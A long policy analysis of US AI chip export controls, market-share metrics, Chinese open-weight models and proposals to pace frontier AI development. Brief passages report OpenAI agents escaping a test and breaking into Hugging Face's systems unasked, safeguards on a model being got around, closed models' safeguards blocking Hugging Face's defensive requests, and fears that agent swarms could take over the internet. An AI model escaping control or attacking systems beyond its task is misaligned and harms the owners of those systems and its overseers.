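Congress is now trying to close the gaps in the equipment controls. The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) would give allied countries 150 days to adopt American standards for exports of chipmaking equipment. Companies from countries that didn't would then face penalties and limited access to the American market, according to 葉 (2026), in *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*. The bill matters most for DUV machines, which SMIC uses to make its best chips, and for their maintenance.

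China accounts for about 20% of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimates that the bill could cut the company's 2028 revenue by 10%. The Japanese companies Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon would face the same rules. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that six European governments, led by the Dutch, oppose the bill. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that allies must agree on controls and that Europe's own controls had no leaks. Pete Ricketts, the senator behind the bill, thinks it is needed to stop China from building its own chip industry.

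Lawmakers want to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defense bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that they had moved three export-control measures aimed at China into that bill by July. The MATCH Act appears to be one of them. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to three such measures, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, but Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

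A ban on new machines would probably take some time to affect Chinese production. Chinese factories have stockpiled foreign machines, and in 2024 executives in the industry said their Chinese customers were struggling to put them all to use. Limits on maintenance would affect production sooner, since they apply to the machines SMIC already has. They would also give Chinese factories a strong reason to buy from Chinese toolmakers, which supplied only about 10 to 15% of the equipment bought in China in 2023.

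## The world market share of American AI technology

Controls on chipmaking tools also limit what Huawei can sell outside China, which matters to officials who judge the AI race by how much of the world uses American technology. At a summit in Pittsburgh on July 15, 2025, David Sacks applied his 80% target to companies. The Washington Examiner's *White House AI czar says US must outcompete China in technology innovation* (2025) quotes him as saying that if American companies had 80% of the market in five years, "it means we won", but if Huawei had 80%, "it means we did something very, very wrong". Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, told an Axios event that "the metric is market share" and that the race was about getting most of the world to use the whole American technology stack of chips, models and applications.

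Under Sacks's test, every American company's market share counts toward a win, but only Huawei's counts toward a loss, and Huawei is much bigger in chips than in models. The United States would not have lost by this definition even if Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot together supplied 80% of the world's AI models. Sacks has also described the market both as AI in general and as global compute, and the American shares of the two can be very different.

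### Why a large share might be worth having

Ron Wright, co-founder of a coalition of AI businesses, gave the usual argument in the Washington Examiner's *America won’t win the AI race by ceding markets* (2026). Developers build tools for the technology they already use, and governments buy products that fit what they have, so a technology that spreads early is hard to displace. A programmer who has spent years writing for Nvidia's chips would have to rewrite and retest much of that work to switch to Huawei's. Sales abroad also pay for research, which helps American companies keep the better product. The coalition's members would profit from looser controls, so Wright has an interest in the argument, but much of it is ordinary business economics.

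Market share may also give Washington power over users. Governments can make companies based at home obey some of their laws abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) describes how an American company that runs a data center in another country could keep records for the US government, check what customers do with the chips, or enforce rules on those customers. Export controls mostly work before a chip leaves the country, while the operator of a data center can cut off a customer years later.

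These benefits come from different parts of the stack. A free American open-weight model gets developers used to American technology, but it earns little and gives Washington no way to cut anyone off. A data center that an American company runs in Kenya earns money and gives Washington some control, even if every customer there uses a Chinese model.

### One customer, five market shares

An analyst can measure market share for chips, cloud services, models or applications. The measure can be revenue, chips shipped, downloads or tokens, which are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Suppose a company in Brazil processes a billion tokens a month. It downloads a Chinese open-weight model for 900 million tokens of routine work and runs it on Nvidia chips that it rents from an American cloud company for $450. It sends the hardest 100 million tokens to an American model on the same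 cloud for $1,000.

| What the analyst counts | American share |
|---|---|
| Chips that do the work | 100% |
| Cloud services | 100% |
| Spending, by the model's country of origin | 69% |
| Tokens, by the model's country of origin | 10% |
| Models downloaded | 0% |

Every dollar goes to American companies because the Chinese developer gave its model away. By Sacks's 80% standard, the United States wins this customer in chips and cloud services but loses it in models. If the company puts both models behind a chatbot it built itself, the application is Brazilian.

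Customers also mix American and Chinese technology. Coinbase, an American cryptocurrency exchange, sends its engineers' requests by default to cheaper Chinese models such as GLM-5.2, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) points out that DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on Nvidia's H800 chips. When someone runs R1 on Nvidia chips, Nvidia has gained from both the training and the use of a model that competes with American ones.

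Krishnan suggested that the government could count tokens. Axios called this much easier said than done, especially for Chinese technology. Many companies download Chinese open-weight models and run them on their own servers, and they have no reason to tell anyone how many tokens they process. A count based on the cloud services that publish figures would therefore probably overstate the American share.

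### Current shares by layer

The figures below come from estimates by ChinaTalk and Epoch AI, Rhodium Group's data on downloads, and the study of data centers by Richardson and colleagues. They cover different years, and several are rough.

| Layer and measure | American share | Chinese share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips: computing power of the world's stock, by supplier, early 2026 | about 95% | about 5% |
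| Data centers: AI compute by location, since 2022 | about 72% | about 10% |
| Data centers outside the US: value of projects by operator, to 2024 | 48% | 5% |
| Models: downloads from the website Hugging Face, 2025 | 31% | 41% |
| Models and applications: AI revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and six leading Chinese companies | about 91% | about 9% |

The chip figure comes from ChinaTalk's count of 904,000 H100-equivalents from Chinese suppliers, out of a world stock of about 20 million. Nearly all the rest are American designs, although TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan and two South Korean companies supply about 85% of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Measured by chip design, the American share is far above Sacks's target.

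The American share of AI compute, measured by where the chips are located, is already below 80%. Selling more chips abroad would lower it further, because every chip that Nvidia ships to India or Saudi Arabia adds to the compute outside the United States. An official who wants the world to build on American technology should therefore measure the American share by who supplies the chips. Measuring by location suits an official who wants the computing power to stay in the United States.

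Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies ran only 18% of the projects, but these included many of the largest. The researchers could not identify an operator for more than a third of the total value. American companies accounted for about 75% of the remaining value. The researchers also probably undercounted Chinese operators, since information about projects in China is scarce. Their data end in 2024, but later figures also show an American lead. Rhodium Group found that American AI companies spent ten times as much on data centers as Chinese ones in 2025, up from five times in 2022 and 2023. It also found that Chinese cloud providers had almost no part in the world market for AI computing.

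Applications are the hardest layer to measure because one product can combine a Brazilian interface, a Chinese model and an American cloud. The revenue figure in the table is a rough substitute because it leaves out Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies, as well as nearly everyone who uses a free model.

The result also depends on which layers are counted. Krishnan's stack has three, and the United States does well in most of them. Rhodium Group uses eight, including raw materials, telephone networks and devices, because it expects AI to run increasingly in robots, cars and factories. China refines most of the important minerals and made 47% of the world's smartphone exports in 2023. An official who used the longer list would have to conclude that the United States can't reach 80% in several layers, even with its allies' help.

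### The spread of Chinese open-weight models

In 2025, developers downloaded Chinese models from Hugging Face more than 2 billion times and American models about 1.6 billion times. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for more than 1.4 billion downloads, compared with 544 million for Meta's models and 484 million for DeepSeek's.

Downloads are a weak measure of use. One automated system can download the same model thousands of times, and a developer may try a model once and delete it. Alibaba also released more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, which gave people more to download. Most importantly, download counts exclude the closed models that earn OpenAI and Anthropic their money, because nobody can download them. The 41% therefore shows that China leads among open models, but not that it has 41% of the world's AI use.

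Growth rates can mislead too. In September 2025, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, but January was when most of the world first heard of the company. CAISI's duties include assessing the adoption of foreign AI, so the government has an office that could produce better figures.

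Jin and colleagues found that American and Chinese scientists referred to Chinese models in papers at similar rates, and that the papers of researchers at American companies showed they used the models too. American developers at first adopted Chinese models about as quickly as Chinese developers did, but their use leveled off sooner. Chinese models hardly appear in US patents, however, while Llama, ChatGPT and Claude appear often. Jin and colleagues think legal and political caution keeps companies from naming Chinese models in patents. That is plausible, since the companies' own researchers use these models, but American companies may also prefer American models for products they intend to sell.

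The Chinese models spread because they are cheap and because nobody can withdraw them. Companies that use a Chinese model for routine work and American models for difficult tasks can cut the cost of running AI by as much as 90%, according to Rhodium Group. Coinbase nearly halved its AI spending while using AI more, though it made several other changes at the same time.

It is less clear how much China gains. A developer earns little from a model it gives away, and Beijing can't withdraw a model from someone who has already downloaded it. Customers can also switch models far more easily than replace their chips. Rhodium Group therefore expects Beijing to try to use the popularity of Chinese models to sell Chinese applications, devices and eventually data centers. In October 2026, Chinese state media said that Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas (Stan, 2026,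 *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’*).

Some of this may be a side effect of the export controls. Jin and colleagues measured how often developers copied open AI projects to modify them. Around major American policy announcements, copying rose by 0.143 copies per project per week among projects associated with China, and by 0.012 among those associated with the United States. The rise was most pronounced around controls on advanced chips. A shortage of chips gives developers a reason to share models and make them cheaper to run, and foreign customers want cheap, open models. The controls may therefore have reduced the United States' share in models while protecting its share in chips.

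The evidence for this is only suggestive. The study shows when Chinese developers became more active, but not that the controls caused Alibaba to release its models or foreigners to adopt them. Chinese policy had also encouraged open innovation since at least 2015, and Meta released open-weight models even though it had no shortage of chips.

### Huawei's exports and the controls on tools

Huawei has tried to sell small numbers of its Ascend chips to the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Malaysia, with little success. Rhodium Group attributes this to fear of an American reaction. The US government has made alignment with its export controls a condition of some trade deals, and it says Huawei's chips violate those controls because they contain American technology. A country that bought a few thousand Ascends could also lose access to far more Nvidia chips.

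Huawei would have struggled even without this pressure. Its main 910C system needs two and a half times as much electricity as a comparable Nvidia system for the same computing power, which is a serious drawback in countries where electricity is scarce. Huawei also has few chips to spare. If it exported a tenth of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects it to make in 2026, that would be about 88,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.4% of Nvidia's production that year.

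These numbers support Miller's view that the controls on chipmaking tools are a major reason Huawei has so little to sell abroad. The controls reduce American toolmakers' sales in China but protect the American share of the world chip market.

Critics can answer that this protection won't last, and can cite telephone networks as a precedent. Beijing reportedly told Chinese operators to buy at least 70% of their 4G equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and raised that to more than 90% for 5G. With that guaranteed home market, the two companies have won about half of sales of 5G radio equipment outside China and the G7 since 2018. The same could happen with AI chips if Huawei solves its production problems. But Beijing reserved its telecom market for Chinese companies as industrial policy, so the precedent doesn't show that allowing American companies to sell AI chips in China would let them keep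 the market there.

### Amodei and Krishnan on selling chips to China

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued at the Axios event that selling chips to China defeats the purpose of the market-share policy, because even older American chips help Chinese companies improve their models, which then compete with American models around the world. Krishnan replied that the sales take revenue from companies like Huawei and so slow their technical progress. The Chinese government may have agreed, since it had just told its large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia chips.

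Amodei and Krishnan are mostly talking about different markets. Amodei, whose company sells AI models, worries about the American share of the model market, while Krishnan's reply concerns chips. Both could be right, in which case the United States would have to choose whether to protect its share of models or its share of chips.

Krishnan's reply depends on Nvidia's chips replacing Huawei's. As long as Huawei sells everything it makes, an extra Nvidia chip sold in China takes little revenue from Huawei. More Nvidia chips in China could even free some of Huawei's chips for export, which would reduce the American share abroad. His argument would be stronger if Chinese factories began producing more chips than Chinese customers wanted.

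Amodei's argument depends on chips making a large difference to Chinese models. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the gap with the United States was mainly in compute, and that Chinese developers were far from being able to train models as large as the biggest American ones. But foreign customers may choose models for reasons other than quality. Developers adopted Qwen and DeepSeek in large numbers while both were months behind American models, because they were cheap and open. More chips might help Chinese companies less by improving their models than by letting them serve foreign customers from their own data centers, which would bring in revenue that free downloads don't.

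### The AI Diffusion Rule

The aims of limiting compute and spreading American technology conflicted most clearly in the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule left 18 close allies largely free to buy American AI chips and kept the ban on sales to China. Most other countries could each buy roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027, with larger amounts for approved companies. The rule's designers wanted to prevent diversion and keep the largest data centers in the United States and allied countries.

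A cap on sales to India, Brazil or Saudi Arabia looks like a mistake to someone who wants American technology to have 80% of the world market, because China could win those customers. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would drop the rule that set such caps, it objected to the burden on American companies and the damage to relations with dozens of second-tier countries.

How much market share the rule would have cost depends on what Huawei could supply. Suppose a country would buy 200,000 American chips and 2,000 from Huawei if it could, and the rule limits it to 50,000 American ones:

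| | American chips | Huawei chips | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 200,000 | 2,000 | 99% |
| Cap, and Huawei can't supply more | 50,000 | 2,000 | 96% |
| Cap, and Huawei fills the gap | 50,000 | 152,000 | 25% |

Because Huawei was so short of chips in 2025, the second outcome was much more likely than the third. American companies would have lost revenue, and the country would have had less compute, but the American share would hardly have changed. The Bureau of Industry and Security never enforced the rule, according to its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), so there are no results to check this against.

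That document, the November 2026 rule on remote access, also requires licenses for Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries, which brings back limits on some of the same markets. American buyers that meet certain reporting requirements are exempt, so Microsoft can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian cloud company can. The exemption may raise the American share of cloud services in these countries, but a government that wants data centers under local control has a new reason to look for another supplier.

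The administration has been more generous in the Persian Gulf. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. If a GB300 is about as powerful as a B200, each approval covers some 88,000 H100-equivalents, more than the Diffusion Rule's ordinary limit for a whole country. Huawei had tried to sell its own chips in both countries.

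### What the American AI Exports Program has delivered

President Trump set up the American AI Exports Program by executive order in July 2025. It invites groups of companies to offer foreign buyers a complete package of hardware, data storage, models, security and applications. Approved groups may get federal financing, faster export license reviews and help from American diplomats. The Commerce Department's International Trade Administration wants the world's next generation of AI infrastructure to rest on "American technology, standards, and values".

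The program excludes Chinese companies and technologies, as Simpson Thacher's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program* (2026) explains, so it is an attempt to win market share in every layer of AI technology at once. But a customer who buys an approved package to get the chips can probably still download the Chinese model Qwen and run it on them.

Companies submitted 78 applications during the application period, which ran from April 1 to June 30, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration (2026). Commerce official David Fogel said this was three times as many as the department had expected, though officials also warned that Commerce and the State Department were short of staff for the work (*US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race*, 2026). In mid-November the department chose the first 33 packages and said that from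 November 30 companies could apply for support on particular foreign deals, according to the Chinese news service Cailian Press (2026). The administration planned to promote companies including Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic.

By early December the program had produced a list of approved packages but had hardly had time to produce sales. The number of applications shows that companies want federal financing and quicker licenses.

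Even large sales would not prove that the program worked. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn that the government could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Nvidia and Microsoft already sell worldwide, and Chinese cloud companies rarely compete with them for AI customers. A sale serves this aim only if a Chinese company would otherwise have won it. Commerce could look for such sales by comparing the groups it approved with the applicants it turned down, although it presumably approved the groups most likely to succeed anyway.

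### Whether market share brings leverage

Skeptics doubt that a large market share gives the United States much power over users, and an incident in June 2026 supports their view for models. Days after Anthropic released Fable 5, someone found a way around its safeguards, and an export-control order shut off the model for all users. Washington did not intend to pressure foreign customers, but they learned that they could lose an American model overnight. Rhodium Group describes a backlash from businesses and from governments that want AI under their own control, and thinks it made Chinese open-weight models more attractive.

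American companies can have the same problem. When Hugging Face discovered a break-in on its systems, it tried using closed models to respond, but their safeguards blocked its requests. It then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to contain the attack, which had come from OpenAI models that escaped a test.

A government may thus be able to use its leverage over models only a few times, because customers learn from each use to keep a substitute ready, and good substitutes are free. Chips are harder to replace. Governments in the Gulf and Southeast Asia backed away from small purchases of Huawei chips partly because they feared losing access to American ones. No other supplier could replace Nvidia in the quantities they wanted, so the threat worked, and it will keep working as long as Huawei's output stays small.

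## How large a lead is needed, and for how long

People who agree that the best Chinese AI models are about four to seven months behind the best American ones, and that China has far less compute, can still disagree about whether the export controls are worth having. One may think a few months could decide the contest, while another expects such a lead to fade and cares more about whether China will be making its own advanced chips in ten years.

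### AI that improves AI

Much of this disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build the next generation of AI. Rhodium Group treats it as a matter of degree. AI companies have used AI for years to write code and make chips run more efficiently. In full recursive self-improvement, models would build their successors without human help, which isn't possible yet but may be getting close. For Rhodium, the basic question about the controls is whether full self-improvement would give the leader a decisive advantage or take effect gradually.

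According to Rhodium, Anthropic and many China hawks think the United States has a limited time to use its advantage in compute, and that any delay in tightening the controls could give that advantage away. Rhodium contrasts them with Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, and other influential people in technology, who regard self-improvement as one more step in normal AI development. This second group also expects tighter controls to speed up China's self-reliance and waste a chance to keep the country dependent on American compute.

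Anthropic's statements mostly fit this description. Its policy paper *2028* (2026) says that if the United States and its allies act now, they may be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, but that the opportunity may not last. A laboratory with more compute can run more experiments, which lead it to better algorithms, and Anthropic expects this effect to grow as models do more of the research. In a January essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), Amodei wrote that China was several years behind in producing frontier chips in quantity, and that the critical period for building very powerful AI would probably fall within those years. If he is right, what Chinese factories can make in 2035 hardly matters. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the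 gap.

Anthropic's paper is more cautious than Rhodium's summary because it warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. Anthropic expects a continuing contest, and on that view even a two-year lead would have to be defended. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers for customers, so it has a commercial interest in the policy it recommends.

Huang's complaint that the controls made Nvidia give up a $50 billion market to Huawei fits the second half of the position Rhodium attributes to him. But the complaint is about lost customers, and someone who expected full self-improvement next year could make it too. The evidence that Huang plays down self-improvement is Rhodium's summary. Other people do play it down; for example, CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of a July 2025 expert workshop, describes observers who see AI's use in research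 as a "mundane extension of existing software tools".

Critics also say that nobody has explained what the winner would gain. According to The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American policy came to be based on the fear that China would reach artificial general intelligence first and use it for "unspecified advantages". Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a small advantage in models becomes military domination, and why manufacturing, energy and alliances should stop mattering. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, the United States may not be able to control it.

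### What METR found at Anthropic

The best public evidence on self-improvement comes from METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and that it guessed AI caused about 80% of the speedup.

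If models improve twice as fast as before, a six-month lead contains as much progress as a one-year lead used to. This supports Anthropic's view that a lead of months matters, as long as the faster pace continues. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. In one extrapolation quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, and research is plausibly close to fully automated by the end of that year.

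The size of the speedup is uncertain, though. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may be a poor guide to messier work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR writes in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of that material had several plausible interpretations.

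AI's share of the speedup is in dispute as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

research speed ∝ labor^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor here includes the work that AI does, and compute means the chips that run experiments. Doubling both makes a company's research go twice as fast, while doubling only labor makes it go about 1.5 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had strong reason to buy more research compute as its researchers became more productive, and that counting this purchase brings AI's share of the speedup below half. That would make chip controls more powerful, because a Chinese laboratory with equally good AI assistants but no extra chips would benefit much less from the assistants.

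METR studied one American company, so its work doesn't show whether the leader's advantage over its rivals grows. Chinese developers may get a similar boost once their models are as good as the ones that sped up Anthropic's research. If they reach that point seven months later, the Americans will have had seven months of faster progress before them. One year of faster progress at Anthropic doesn't show whether the Americans could turn that head start into a permanent lead, which is the question Rhodium started with.

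### Judging the controls early or late

Suppose strict controls would give the United States a lead of 12 months in 2028, but push China into building a chip industry that cuts the lead to 2 months by 2035. Loose controls would keep the lead at 6 months throughout.

| | Strict controls | Loose controls | Advantage of strict controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in 2028 | 12 months | 6 months | 6 months |
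| Lead in 2035 | 2 months | 6 months | −4 months |

Strict controls are the better choice if AI will settle the contest by 2028, and loose ones are better if it won't. If a month of lead is worth the same at either date, strict controls are better whenever the chance of an early decision is above 40%, the point at which the expected gain and loss in months of lead are equal (0.4 × 6 = 0.6 × 4). Two officials with identical forecasts of the lead could therefore disagree about the policy because one puts that chance at 30% and the other at 50%.

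The example assumes that strict controls eventually shrink the lead, which Anthropic disputes. It sees little evidence that Beijing's chip programs, which predate the controls, will threaten the American position. So far the controls seem to have reduced the number of AI chips China makes. If they never increase that number, strict controls are better in both years, and one can prefer them without a view on self-improvement. The case against strict controls holds only if the contest lasts long enough for Chinese factories to catch up and the controls help them do it.

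The expected date also affects which controls are worth adding. A new ban on chipmaking machines would barely reduce Chinese compute by 2028, because Chinese factories have stockpiled machines. Cutting off access to rented chips would reduce it within months.

### A lead large enough to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei proposed a different use for a lead. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* argues that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. One reason he gave was that progress had become drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet.

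Much of this is a forecast. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low. But Amodei wants the extra time before models reach a critical level, and thinks "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger.

Amodei's plan has three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace, and governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian states. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposed a legal speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and said the United States should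 hold "the line on export controls" while it talks to China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) says Amodei backs the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act.

The controls matter to this plan because American developers can slow down safely only if China doesn't overtake them. In June, Amodei had described export controls more modestly, listing them among policies that "preserve optionality", meaning they keep choices open for later. A slowdown would be one of those choices.

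A fall in the US lead from eight months to three is a setback under Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead. Under Amodei's aim, the lead may still have served its purpose if American developers used the five months to make their models safer, but benchmarks don't measure whether they did.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that companies should set the pace at all. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. A slowdown that preserves every company's position benefits the leader. Still, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, whose companies were behind, responded favorably.

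### How long a lead lasts

Call the American lead L, in months. Let s be the speed of American progress and r the speed of Chinese progress, where 1 means the normal pace of one month's progress per month. Each month China gains r − s, so the lead lasts

L / (r − s) months

If r is no greater than s, China never catches up. The table applies the formula to a lead of eight months. Its last column gives the delay, which is how much later American developers reach a given level than they would have at full speed. That delay is the extra time for safety work.

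| American speed | Chinese speed | Lead lasts | Delay gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 8 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 16 months | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 40 months | 20 months |

If American developers go at half speed, their lead lasts twice as long as it would if they stopped, but the total delay is the same. In 16 months at half speed, they make eight months of progress, so they end up eight months later than they would have been. As long as China keeps its normal pace, the most they can delay without losing the lead is the length of the lead itself, however they spread it out.

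To get Amodei's extra year or two, the United States would therefore need a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is also the range Anthropic hoped for in May. The measured lead of four to seven months would give it only four to seven extra months. Using all of that lead would also leave the two countries level, and Amodei doesn't want to give up the American lead. If the United States starts eight months ahead and insists on staying three months ahead, it can go at half speed for only ten months, which gives it five extra months.

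Slowing China has a larger effect. In the last row of the table, China's speed falls by less than a third, but the delay rises from 8 months to 20, which is within the range Amodei wants.

### Whether China would slow down too

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, argue that the gap today matters less than the gap there would be if the United States slowed down. They divide Chinese capabilities into those that come from China's own compute, talent and data, and those that come from the United States through smuggled chips, distillation, espionage and other channels. If much of China's progress comes from American models, China will slow down when the Americans do.

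The formula can include this. Suppose a share h of China's normal progress is homegrown and the rest rises and falls with the American pace:

r = h + (1 − h) × s

If 40% of Chinese progress is homegrown and the Americans go at half speed, China's speed is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7, as in the last row of the table. In this version, the delay gained is the lead divided by the homegrown share, or L / h. An eight-month lead gains 20 months if the homegrown share is 40%, 10 months if it is 80%, and 8 months if it is 100%.

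Nobody knows how much of each foreign release depends on the public capabilities of American models. The newsletter essay *America First* proposes measuring this, and speculates that if the answer is "a lot", American companies could slow the frontier and keep their lead without China's agreement. They might not have to slow their internal research very much, since Chinese developers mostly learn from models they can use. But slowing only releases would gain little time for safety if the danger comes from models that companies run internally.

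A slowdown by American companies would automatically reduce the help Chinese developers get from distilling American models, but only export controls can reduce the help they get from smuggled Nvidia chips. If American companies stop releasing better models, Chinese developers have nothing new to distill, though they can go on learning from the old ones for a while. Smuggled chips keep working at full speed whatever American laboratories do.

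tilmanr and Schaeffer single out distillation because it may contribute a lot and seems relatively easy to fix. If Washington could block all American help, and 40% of China's progress is homegrown, China's speed would fall to 0.4. The Americans could then go at half speed and still extend their lead. That assumes Chinese developers can't replace what they lose, which is the old argument about self-reliance in another form. Someone who agrees with Huang could say that the United States should keep China dependent now, so that it can cut off rented chips when a slowdown begins. That might work for rentals, but not for chips already sold.

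### Limits of the calculation

The formula assumes that both countries' speeds are constant, which is a poor assumption if there is recursive self-improvement. Suppose the US is eight months ahead and slows to half speed. China keeps its normal pace for four months, which cuts the lead to six months, and then its own models become good enough to double its research speed. It closes the remaining gap in another four months. The lead lasts 8 months instead of the 16 the formula predicts, and a government that relied on the formula would discover the error very late.

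The opposite error is also possible. The advantage of following a leader runs out as the follower approaches the frontier, so China's progress might slow just as it was about to catch up, even without new controls.

Small errors in estimating China's speed can also greatly change how long the lead lasts. With an eight-month lead and the United States at half speed, the lead lasts 27 months if China's speed is 0.8 and 80 months if it is 0.6. No published measurement is precise enough to distinguish between those speeds. American companies can also move at different speeds. If Anthropic and OpenAI slow down and another American company doesn't, the national lead may hold, but the slowdown will not have made the frontier safer. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and would need government support.

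Theft can also end a lead suddenly. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, warns that the American lead can't be relied on while a foreign state could steal a model's trained parameters or the secrets behind it. Parrack counts more time to improve security and fewer accidents among the benefits of a slower pace. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might slow progress less than the formula implies.

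Parrack's main argument is that counting months is a mistake because the real American advantage is in compute, where the United States leads by about nine to one. The leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which Parrack thinks may let it do research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. If so, the Americans could return to full speed after being caught and rebuild an eight-month lead in about nine months (8 ÷ 0.9). Even with equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers.

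This is encouraging for supporters of the controls, since compute is what the controls restrict most directly. But the conversion from chips to speed is a guess, and past evidence gives reason to doubt it. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, yet CAISI put Zhipu's GLM-5.2 only about six months behind the American frontier. Distillation may partly explain why the gap is so small. Parrack also considers the possibility that China could pool its compute while American companies could not, and that the controls could fail during a slowdown.

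Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China's government to refuse any agreement on pacing that leaves China permanently in second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. If Washington offered to ease the chip controls in return for a Chinese slowdown, the controls would become more like ordinary sanctions. Success would then mean that China slowed down too, even if the American lead shrank as a result. Amodei wants to negotiate while keeping the controls in place, which protects the lead but gives Beijing less reason to agree.

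## Sales of H20 and H200 chips to China, judged by each aim

Between April 2025 and January 2026, the United States stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, allowed them again, and then made it possible to sell the H200, which calculates almost seven times as fast. Beijing kept out most of the chips that Washington had licensed. Whether these sales were a mistake depends on the aim of the controls and on how many chips arrived.

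### From the H20 stop to the H200 licenses

Nvidia designed the H20 to stay under the limits of October 2023. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told the company it needed a license for the chip anyway, because buyers might use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia at first expected to lose $5.5 billion on the stock it had built up for Chinese customers. It ended up writing down $4.5 billion and forecast another $8 billion of lost sales in the following quarter.

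The US government reversed the decision in July. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) attributes this to personal lobbying by Jensen Huang, who argued to Trump that it was better for China to depend on American chips than to go without them. In August Nvidia and its American rival AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from such sales to China.

Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025. Lutnick had told CNBC that the aim was to "sell the Chinese enough that their developers get addicted to the American technology stack". According to Phenomenal World, the remark so angered Chinese officials that they told developers not to buy the H20, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of all Nvidia chips.

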